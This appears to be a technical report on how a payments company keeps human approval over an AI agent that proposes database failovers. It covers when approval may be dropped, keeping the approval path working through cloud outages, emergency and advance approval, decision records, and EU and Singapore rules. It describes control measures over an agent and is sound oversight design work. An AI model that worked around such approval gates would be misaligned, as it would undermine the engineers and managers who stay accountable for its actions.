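The company should decide separately for each action whether to drop the approval, because an agent's good record on restarts is little evidence of how it will handle failovers. The table lists the company's decisions for four actions that currently need approval.

| Action | Available evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Restart several payment servers at once | About ten live cases a week | Drop the approval after 299 clean trials |
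| Roll back a release that changed the database format | A few cases a year, plus rehearsals | Keep it until engineers have a tested undo |
| Promote region B's lagging database | Four drills a year, plus replays | Keep it |
| Delete the old database in region A | Very few cases | Keep it; waiting costs little |

At ten cases a week, it would take about 30 weeks to reach 299 restart trials. The company could then run restarts without approval if the trials cover both busy and quiet periods and the orchestrator still limits how many servers restart at once. Eight weeks would be enough to reach a 3.8% bound, but the company derived that figure from the costs of a failover, and restarts are frequent enough to justify a stricter target.

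Synchronous replication between the regions could justify dropping the approval for the promotion sooner than more trials would, because it makes a mistaken failover much less harmful. The company would also have to fence region A reliably and test the return move before letting the failover run without approval.

The policy rules should state when a dropped approval must be restored, so that nobody has to argue for it during an outage. The orchestrator should require approval again after any wrong action that affects customers, after a change to the model, its tools or the workflow, and after a missed drill. If the model is hosted, the company should pin the exact version where the provider allows it, because an unannounced update could otherwise change the agent without triggering the rule.

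After a model change, engineers can rerun the whole replay library in a day or two, looking first at the cases where the old and new models' outputs differ. Restarts still require human approval until the new model has passed those replays and built its own record on live incidents.

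## Keeping control when the outage affects the approval system

Rules requiring approval don't help if the approver can't give it. When region A fails at 02:00, the request reaches the approver through alerting software, a phone network, a sign-in service and the orchestrator. If any of these also runs in region A, the same fault can stop payments and prevent the approver from authorizing their recovery.

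### Tracing the approval path

The payments company can list everything that the approver and the orchestrator need between the fault and the decision, and ask what would happen if each item failed along with region A.

| Dependency | If it fails with region A | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | No alarm goes out, or the request shows old readings | Test payments from outside both regions; an alarm if readings stop arriving |
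| The model's interface | The agent can't diagnose the fault or propose a plan | An engineer chooses the workflow from a list |
| Orchestrator | Nobody can reach the request or release the next step | A copy in region B with its own saved history |
| Sign-in | The approver can read the alert but can't prove who she is | A separate sign-in service |
| Paging | Nobody knows that a decision is waiting | A second alerting provider and a printed phone list |
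| Chat | The approver can't consult other engineers | A telephone conference line |
| The approver's network | Her laptop can't reach the approval page | A mobile connection, and a second approver in another place |

Each item also has its own dependencies, which are easier to miss. On 12 and 13 November 2026, an outage of Microsoft 365, a package of email and office services, cut off email at organisations around the world. Some Australian clinics went back to paper prescriptions. In HeadTopics' *Microsoft outage lasting 18 hours disrupts millions*, Michael Bonning, president of the Australian Medical Association, explains that signing in to much prescribing software requires access to a Microsoft-supported email account. *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, a Eurasia Review commentary on the outage, reports that Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines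 for both days because lawyers couldn't rely on receiving the emailed codes they needed to file documents.

The payments company's approvers should therefore sign in with hardware security keys, small devices that prove a person's identity without an emailed code. Chat may be less of a problem. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reported that messages and meetings in Microsoft Teams largely kept working. Engineers who depended on emailed codes could have discussed an approval in Teams but been unable to sign in to the approval system to give it.

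An outage can also make the evidence for an approval request unavailable. Business Today's *Microsoft 365 disruption hits 74 countries; Outlook, Teams and Copilot knocked offline* reported that Microsoft's public status page briefly went offline that day. If the orchestrator can't load a provider's status page, the request should describe the status as unknown, not as "no fault reported".

Engineers also need to set up fallback connections before an outage. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes almost six hours on 30 September and 1 October 2026 when customers had intermittent trouble managing several network services, including Azure Bastion and VPN Gateway, which engineers use to reach private systems. An engineer who had waited until then to create a new private connection might have failed.

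### Sign-in and support failures at AWS in 2025

AWS's Northern Virginia region, us-east-1, had an outage of more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to an empty address record for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

The fault disrupted sign-in from 11:51 p.m. Pacific time until 1:25 a.m. Many people with ordinary AWS user accounts couldn't sign in to the web console in Northern Virginia. Companies that had set up Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for staff, in that region couldn't use it. Customers in other regions also got errors if they used the root credential (the master login to an account) or if their company's identity system went through AWS's general sign-in address.

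A company with nothing running in Northern Virginia could therefore have spent 94 minutes struggling to open the console. A wait that long would cost the payments company $470,000. Keeping the root credential in a safe for emergencies might not have helped, because root logins were also affected.

Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, had a similar problem. Until 1:20 a.m., customers in every region couldn't run queries with ordinary AWS user credentials because Redshift looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Customers whose accounts existed only inside the database were unaffected.

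Customers couldn't open or read support cases either. The support system moved to another region as planned, but a component that supplies account details then returned invalid responses, so the system blocked legitimate users. AWS had designed the system to bypass that component if requests failed, but hadn't allowed for invalid responses. The payments company should let approvers choose the backup sign-in themselves, rather than make it available only when software detects a failure.

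The outage also affected AWS's engineers, who had to repair important internal tools before they could continue the recovery. They had repaired the tools by 1:15 a.m. Customers had trouble launching new servers for nearly 11 hours, although servers already running stayed healthy.

The cause was an out-of-date check, much like an approval that someone uses after conditions have changed. Several copies of a program update DynamoDB's address records. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but then ran into long delays, during which a second copy applied a newer plan. The first copy then overwrote the newer plan with its older one, and the second copy's clean-up process deleted that older plan, which emptied the record. The software couldn't repair the record, so people had to fix it manually.

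### Facebook's engineers locked out in 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost most of their usual ways of reaching the systems they had to repair. A maintenance command meant to measure spare network capacity disconnected all the company's data centres from one another. Facebook had a tool to block such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through. The company's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, then withdrew from the internet because they could no longer reach the data centres.

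Facebook (2021) reported that its engineers couldn't connect through the normal network or the separate network reserved for emergencies. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. According to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021), employees lost company email and internal messaging, and their digital badges stopped opening the offices.

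Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. The equipment inside was also designed to be hard to modify by hand. Facebook's head of infrastructure thought that better daily security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. The payments company might weigh this differently, since every extra hour costs it $300,000.

### Design rules and what they cost

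The orchestrator should run outside the region it is recovering. If a copy in region B handles moves out of region A, the company also needs a copy in region A for the return move. The two copies must never act at once, so only the copy in the destination region should be able to start a plan. A single copy in a third region is simpler but costs more and adds another region that can fail.

The failover should use data plane operations where possible, but avoiding the control plane entirely requires a full-size standby. Suppose the standby costs an extra $300,000 a year and the company fails over once in five years. If the company couldn't add servers for as long as AWS customers had trouble doing so in 2025, and processed no payments during that time, it would lose about $3.2 million. That averages $648,000 a year, so the full-size standby pays for itself only if server launches fail in more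 than 46% of failovers. A cheaper compromise is to keep enough servers running for payments and leave merchant reports off until more servers are available.

A second approval channel helps most if it has its own sign-in service. Suppose a regional failure has a 4% chance of taking down the sign-in service and a 5% chance of taking down the approval page. If these failures are independent, the approver can't answer in 8.8% of regional failures. Adding a second page reduces this to 4.2% if it uses the same sign-in service, and to 0.8% if it has its own.

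The second channel can be the telephone. LBC's *Councils and public services hit by global Microsoft outage* (2026) reported that several Scottish councils asked residents to call during the outage. At the payments company, a duty officer would call the approver on a registered number, read her the request and enter her answer. The approver would also confirm the stored plan's hash. This requires another person to be awake and gives impostors another channel to exploit.

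Finally, the recovery plan has to work without the agent. An engineer should be able to fill in the same form, start the same workflow and go through the same approval. The company also has to maintain and test this route, which will probably be slower. Suppose an engineer answers five minutes after the 02:02 alarm, takes ten minutes to diagnose the fault by hand, and waits five minutes for a second person to review the proposal. If the servers are already running, the service returns at 02:29.

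### Emergency access

Emergency access is a prearranged, logged way for named people to act when normal authorisation is unavailable. For the payments company, it consists of two hardware keys, a printed copy of the failover procedure and an account that doesn't use the normal sign-in service. Two people hold one key each, and both must take part. The account can only fence region A, promote the chosen database copy and redirect customers. Its permissions expire after an hour, and any use alerts the whole on-call team. The agent must not be able to use the account.

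The orchestrator may be down when people need this account, so they run the executor's scripts themselves in the usual order, with fencing before promotion, and write down each command and its result. When the orchestrator restarts, its history may still show the promotion as waiting, so before it resumes, someone has to enter what happened.

An emergency account is an attractive target for attackers, and its keys can be lost or stop working. The company should therefore use the account in a drill at least once a year, with the normal sign-in service switched off.

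### Advance approval

If nobody can answer by any route, the company can rely on an approval that it gave before the outage. The head of payments signs this advance approval for one exact plan and a maximum loss of 60 seconds of payments. The orchestrator may use it only if all these conditions hold:

- Test payments from all four outside locations have failed for at least ten minutes.
- Region B passes its own test payments and has enough servers.
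- The last measured replication lag was under 30 seconds.
- Engineers have recorded no change to region A in the past hour.
- The orchestrator has tried every approver through both channels for 15 minutes.

The orchestrator must still confirm the fencing before it promotes the database. If the orchestrator starts trying to reach approvers at minute 5, it can begin the failover at minute 20 and restore the service by minute 27.

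Approving an action before an outage is still a human decision, because a person with the authority to accept the loss has considered that specific action and set its limits. That person can withdraw the approval, and it expires after one use, after 90 days, or after any change to the plan. Conventional code checks the conditions, so the agent can't decide that they are met.

However, with advance approval, nobody judges the particular outage. In the example, engineers finished a network change two minutes before region A failed, so the fourth condition would block the advance approval. But if they had forgotten to record the change, the orchestrator would go ahead, even though a human approver might have remembered the change.

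The checks can also be wrong. During the 2025 outage, some of AWS's health checks alternated between passing and failing even though the equipment behind them was healthy. Automatic failover then removed working capacity until engineers disabled the failover. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way. The payments company's one-use rule similarly stops faulty checks from moving the service back and forth.

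The earlier cost formula gives a rough idea of how long to keep looking for an approver. With the original figures, a review saves an average of $30,000, the cost of six more minutes of outage. If a wrong failover costs $7 million, about as much as an outage on the scale of GitHub's, a review is worth a 42-minute wait. A company that expects losses of that size should give people longer than 15 minutes to answer.

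### Unfinished work after the service returns

When a provider's service returns, its customers may still not know which of their transactions went through. Microsoft said in a preliminary report that the 2026 outage ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, nearly 24 hours after it began, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft 365 Down Again?*. Some users still faced delays while Microsoft worked through a backlog of email. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused the outage.

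The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, took longer to restore its online services. Life.ru's *Сбой Microsoft парализовал работу госучреждений Новой Зеландии* reported that the council had temporarily switched off online services, including bill payments and building applications, but continued to serve people in person. According to Eurasia Review, the council kept its online services closed over the weekend, checked them, and restored them one at a time. They were all working by Monday afternoon, about two days after Microsoft's service returned. Neither account describes the checks.

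A Eurasia Review article argues that an organisation should decide for itself when its agents may resume work. In its hypothetical example, a hospital's agent orders medical supplies just before its connection fails. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. When the connection returns, the agent's records still show the order as waiting for confirmation. Reordering without checking could bring a second shipment, but stopping all orders could leave the hospital short of supplies. Someone therefore has to check the order number with the supplier and find out whether the original spending approval is still valid.

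The payments company faces the same question about the 400 payments that region A stored but never copied. Once engineers recover the old database, they can use payment IDs to compare those payments with the records of region B and the receiving banks. The figures below are invented.

| What the records show | Payments | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The bank paid it; region B has no record | 310 | Add the record; do not pay again |
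| The bank never received it | 60 | Pay once, if the customer still wants it |
| The bank paid it; the customer paid again through region B | 25 | Refund the second payment |
| The records disagree on the amount or recipient | 5 | A person investigates |

If the agent retried all 400 payments, it could send at least 335 of them a second time. Reusing the original ID would let a bank recognise a repeat, but only while the bank still has that ID. If a bank deletes IDs after 24 hours and region A returns on the third day, the bank could treat a repeated payment as new. The agent can match the records and draft corrections, but a person should approve any that move money.

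Retries can also overload a system that has only just recovered. In AWS's outage, the software that manages physical servers had to reconnect to a huge number of them at once. Many attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, until the software stopped making progress. Engineers limited new work and restarted selected machines, which resolved the problem in a little over an hour. The payments company's orchestrator should likewise hold all unfinished tasks and release them in small batches once staff have checked the records.

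### Approving the move back

Failback needs a separate approval because the original decision was about leaving a failed region, and region B is now working. Moving back puts a working service at risk, and waiting does little harm.

ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna's explanation of how a transfer of traffic contributed to the outage. About 15 hours beforehand, Teams moved its traffic to the network gateway that email also used. Microsoft considers such moves normal. Nearly 14% of the server capacity for its gateways was already out of service, and a software fix deployed in July contained an undiscovered defect. The extra load and missing capacity together exposed the defect. As servers stopped responding, others took on their traffic and failed too, until more than 80% were unresponsive.

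The approver for a failback therefore needs proof that region A's original fault is gone and evidence of its current condition, including its spare capacity, any changes since the failure, and whether its database copy is current. Staff should reconcile the stranded payments before she approves the failback, because rebuilding region A's database could destroy the only record of some of them. The company can first run merchant reports, which only read data, in region A for a day. If that works, it can move payments there during a quiet hour.

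### Practising recovery without the agent

If the agent normally diagnoses faults and selects the workflow, engineers will get little practice at either. They may then have to do both by hand in the worst outage, when the model is also unavailable.

Facebook credited its regular "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, with helping it restart safely in 2021. The drills had taught its engineers that restoring everything at once could cause new crashes and that the sudden rise in power use could endanger electrical systems. They increased the load gradually and had no further system-wide failures. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of its whole internal network, so the drills had not prepared engineers for being locked out.

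The payments company holds four full drills a year. It could run one without the agent and another without the normal sign-in service. If eight on-call engineers take turns leading the annual agent-free drill, each leads it only once in eight years. The others can practise in smaller exercises, where they work from the printed procedure, diagnose a recorded fault and explain which workflow they would start.

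Drills should also cover the return to normal operation. Eurasia Review suggests asking a vendor to simulate an order that the supplier accepts without sending a confirmation. An employee checks the order through another channel, and the vendor then reconnects the agent. The next shift must work out what happened and complete exactly one purchase. The payments company can run the same exercise with a payment and test whether it can stop the agent from sending money while still letting it read records.

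## Keeping records and meeting legal duties

Suppose the approver authorises the move to region B at 02:15, and a week later engineers discover that the move was unnecessary. The network change that finished at 01:58 had cut region A's servers off from their storage. Reversing that change would have restored the service in about eight minutes without stranding any payments. The company has to find out why nobody realised this at the time, and it may have to explain the mistake to its customers and a regulator.

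### What the decision record contains

A change record like the one EWOK opens shows that someone authorised a change, but an investigator also needs to know what information the agent and the approver had when they decided. The orchestrator should save copies of this information as the recovery proceeds, rather than links to it, because monitoring software deletes old readings and providers edit their status pages. The table shows an invented record for the payments service.

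| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent's inputs | Alarm at 02:02; failed test payments from four outside locations; failed storage tests in three zones; change record "office connection", finished 01:58; copy of the provider's status page |
| Proposal | 02:05: region A has lost its storage; fail over to copy B-2 in ungraceful mode; lose at most 60 seconds of payments; hash of the plan |
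| Versions | Exact model version; agent instructions 31; failover workflow 14; policy rules 9 |
| Request as shown | Saved copy of the page, with the network change under "Evidence against" |
| Approver | On-call engineer, employee 2291, signed in with a hardware key |
| Answer | Opened 02:10; viewed storage results 02:12; approved 02:15; reason: "The network change affected only the office connection" |
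| Checks and actions | 02:05 plan started; 02:11 servers ready in region B; 02:15 recheck passed; 02:16 region A fenced; 02:17 B-2 promoted, 20 seconds behind; 02:19 customers redirected |
| Result | 02:22 test payments succeeded; 400 payments stranded in region A |

The investigator can use this to trace the mistake. The agent had the change record, the request displayed it, and the approver took it into account. But the engineer who wrote the record had mentioned the office connection and not the storage connection. Replacing the model or retraining the approver would not fix that omission. If the saved page had left out the network change, the investigator would look instead at the code that builds the request.

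The version numbers let engineers rerun the agent's diagnosis with the same inputs, unless the supplier has withdrawn that version of the language model. Repeated runs can show how often the agent makes the mistake. Because the model can give a different answer each time, engineers need the saved proposal to see what the agent proposed that night.

The record can include the agent's written reasoning, but an investigator shouldn't rely on that reasoning to explain how the agent reached its proposal. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain an agent's actions. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends logs that nobody can delete. The payments company should keep its records outside region A and give neither the agent nor the approver permission to change them.

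The orchestrator also has to record refusals and expired requests, or the company can't calculate how often approvers turn down correct proposals. If an approver answers by telephone, the record should name both the approver and the duty officer who entered the answer.

### What Region switch's reports cover

Region switch can produce part of this record. According to AWS's *Amazon Application Recovery Controller region switch now supports three new capabilities* (2025), it can generate a PDF report for compliance purposes after each run of a plan and save it to storage that the customer chooses. The report contains a timeline of the recovery, the resources involved, the states of any optional application alarms, and the calculated recovery time. Engineers have to turn on the feature for each plan.

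AWS's description of the report's contents doesn't mention the agent's inputs, its reasoning, the model version or the page the approver saw. In the payments company's design, the executor starts the plan only after the agent has diagnosed the problem and proposed the failover. The plan then adds servers in region B and waits for the approver's answer. The executor can put a summary of the agent's reasons in the plan's comment field, but the company has to store the evidence itself and link it to the report through the plan's execution ID.

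The report would be good evidence that the company switched regions and of how long the plan took. It could not show why the unnecessary failover in the example happened, because every step in the plan worked.

### Whether the EU AI Act's oversight duty applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its entry on critical infrastructure includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure.

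Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes a safety component as something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function. The payments agent protects the availability of a service and its records. Its mistakes may lose customers money, but they don't cause floods or fires in buildings.

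The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, support this reading. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, identifies three conditions that must all hold:

- The provider intends the system to be a safety component.
- The system's use concerns the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
- A government has designated the organisation using the system as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

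The draft's example of a high-risk system in this category is one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The European Commission excludes systems such as tools for managing trouble tickets, optimising a network and predicting its load. An agent that proposes failovers for a payments service is closer to these tools, although the draft doesn't discuss such an agent.

The approval step doesn't keep the agent out of the high-risk category. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that under the draft guidelines a system can be high-risk even if people are involved in its decisions, because the classification depends on its intended purpose. The supplier of a general-purpose agent also has to consider uses it never planned. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a system with many possible uses is high-risk if a high-risk use is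 reasonably foreseeable and the supplier hasn't expressly and consistently excluded it.

A recovery agent could therefore be high-risk elsewhere. For example, a water company designated as a critical entity might use one to keep its pressure-monitoring system running. Under the draft, an AI pressure sensor is a safety component, and so is AI that controls or supervises another system performing a safety function. The company would need legal advice before assuming that its agent was an ordinary operations tool.

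The draft may change. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the draft has no formal timetable for adoption, that even the final guidelines won't be binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new date is fixed and doesn't depend on technical standards being ready. A high-risk system in use before that date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

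### What Article 14 would require

The European Commission's *Article 14* doesn't require a person to approve every action, even for a high-risk system. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, with some exceptions.

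For some actions, a person who watches the agent and can stop it might therefore be enough. A database promotion happens too quickly for a person to stop, so approval beforehand is a more convincing way to provide the same control.

Article 14 also requires that the system can halt "in a safe state". In the payments workflow, whether the state is safe depends on when someone presses the stop button. Before fencing, the company can stop with region A still open. Between fencing and promotion, the records are safe but no customer can pay. If the duty applied, the company would have to work out in advance whether stopping at that point should also reopen region A, and whether it could.

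### What DORA requires of financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, is more directly relevant to the payments company. It covers banks, payment institutions and most other financial firms in the EU, whether or not they use AI.

| Subject | Main requirement | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery objectives | Set an RTO and RPO for each function according to its importance and its possible effect on the market; meet agreed service levels even in extreme scenarios | 12 |
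| Backup | Decide which data to back up and how often; test backup and restoration regularly | 12 |
| Data integrity | Check and reconcile records when recovering from an incident | 12 |
| Testing | Test recovery plans at least once a year and after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions | 11 |
| Records | Keep accessible records of activities before and during a disruption that activates the recovery plans | 11 |
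| Suppliers | Remain fully responsible for compliance when using outside technology services | 28 |

DORA leaves the payments company to justify its own 30-minute and one-minute recovery objectives. The company's four drills a year exceed the minimum frequency, and most firms' tests must include switching from the main systems to the standby. The company must also reconcile its records of the 400 stranded payments, so the recovery isn't complete when service is restored.

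None of these articles requires a person to approve a failover when it happens. Article 9 comes closest, because it requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their technology systems in a controlled way. A supervisor might treat a failover as such a change. The firm could then argue that management had approved it in advance by approving the workflow, its limits and the conditions for using it. That argument would be weaker if an agent could choose a new sequence of steps during the outage.

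DORA therefore allows automatic failover but makes the company account for it. If the company removes an approval step, it should keep the test results and the name of the manager who accepted the risk. Article 5 makes the company's management body, typically its board, ultimately responsible for managing technology risk, so an engineer shouldn't decide alone to remove the step.

### Singapore's guidance on approval

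IMDA's framework, updated in June 2026, deals with approval of agents' actions more directly than either EU law, but it is guidance and creates no legal duty. It recommends approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making payments, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent using a database outside its normal work. The payments company's sorting procedure covers the irreversible actions, but it needs a separate rule for unusual ones. For example, an agent that suddenly reads customer records during a storage fault should trigger an approval request, even though reading changes nothing.

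IMDA advises that approval requests be short and clear, leave out long logs, and include information such as the risk or a confidence score. For a regional failover, where the company can't verify the agent's confidence, the approver would learn more from the test payments and the recent network change than from a score.

The framework suggests auditing approvers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they answer. A low rejection rate or a very fast answer may mean that they aren't reviewing properly, but a reliable agent would also get few rejections, and a practised approver may be quick. With only a handful of failover requests a year, most of them in drills, neither figure can show whether approvers are reviewing properly. The company can use the figures to choose which decisions to examine, then check the saved record to see what the approver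 opened.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for approval in each session before it edits files, but approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. CodeBuddy can still require a new approval if a later command looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed similar ones. Permanent approval reduces the number of requests in programming, where similar commands recur all day. It would suit failovers poorly, because an approval given last year is not evidence that region A has failed today.

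IMDA also recommends denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable. Read literally, this would rule out the payments company's advance approval, which lets the orchestrator act after 15 minutes without an answer. The company could argue that the head of payments has already approved that exact plan under strict conditions. This exception is reasonable when waiting costs $5,000 a minute, but the company should state it in its policy rather than treat silence as consent.

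### Who answers for a wrong failover

In the example, the approver had five minutes, checked the storage results and relied on a false change record. Her name on the decision doesn't show that she caused the unnecessary failover, because legal responsibility is not the same as practical control.

The company answers to its customers under its contracts and to its regulator under DORA. It can't pass its regulatory duties to the agent's supplier or to AWS, though it may be able to recover some of its losses from them. Whether an employee could be personally liable depends on the country, their contract and their conduct. IMDA's framework holds organisations and people accountable for what agents do, and recommends dividing that responsibility explicitly among managers, product teams, security teams and users.

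Practical control was spread more widely. The network engineer controlled the description of the change, the engineers who built the request decided which readings the approver saw, and managers set the RTO and decided how many people were on call. The approver controlled only her answer and what she checked in five minutes. In another of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore divides responsibility similarly for an agent that drafts reports. Users review and approve each draft, but the application's owner remains accountable for ensuring appropriate human oversight.

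The approver can still be at fault. If the request had shown a lag of 90 seconds and she had approved a larger loss without reading the request, she would have missed something she had the time and authority to catch. Even then, the investigator should ask whether the company had trained her and how many other requests it had sent her that night. To judge her fairly, the investigator should consider what a competent engineer could have done with the same page in the same five minutes, which requires the saved copy of the request.

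Blaming approvers for every bad result could also lead them to refuse more often. If an approver refuses a correct proposal, people may blame the cloud provider for the longer outage, but if she approves a wrong failover, they would blame her. In the earlier cost formula, approvers refuse 2% of correct proposals, and at that rate a four-minute review saves more than it costs. If they refused more than about 7%, the review would cost more than it saved, even if they still caught 60% of the agent's mistakes.

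An approver who can never be at fault has less reason to read requests carefully. The company can state her duties before an outage: to read the request, to check anything that looks wrong if time allows, and to refuse or take the task back if she can't support the decision. The people who supply the evidence remain responsible for its accuracy.

An outside supplier may control some of that evidence. IMDA advises organisations to settle security, performance and data-protection obligations in their contracts, and to ask for logs of an agent's tool calls and access history. The payments company should ask for these before it buys the agent. Without the logs, it could be responsible for a wrong failover but unable to find out what the agent had read before proposing it.
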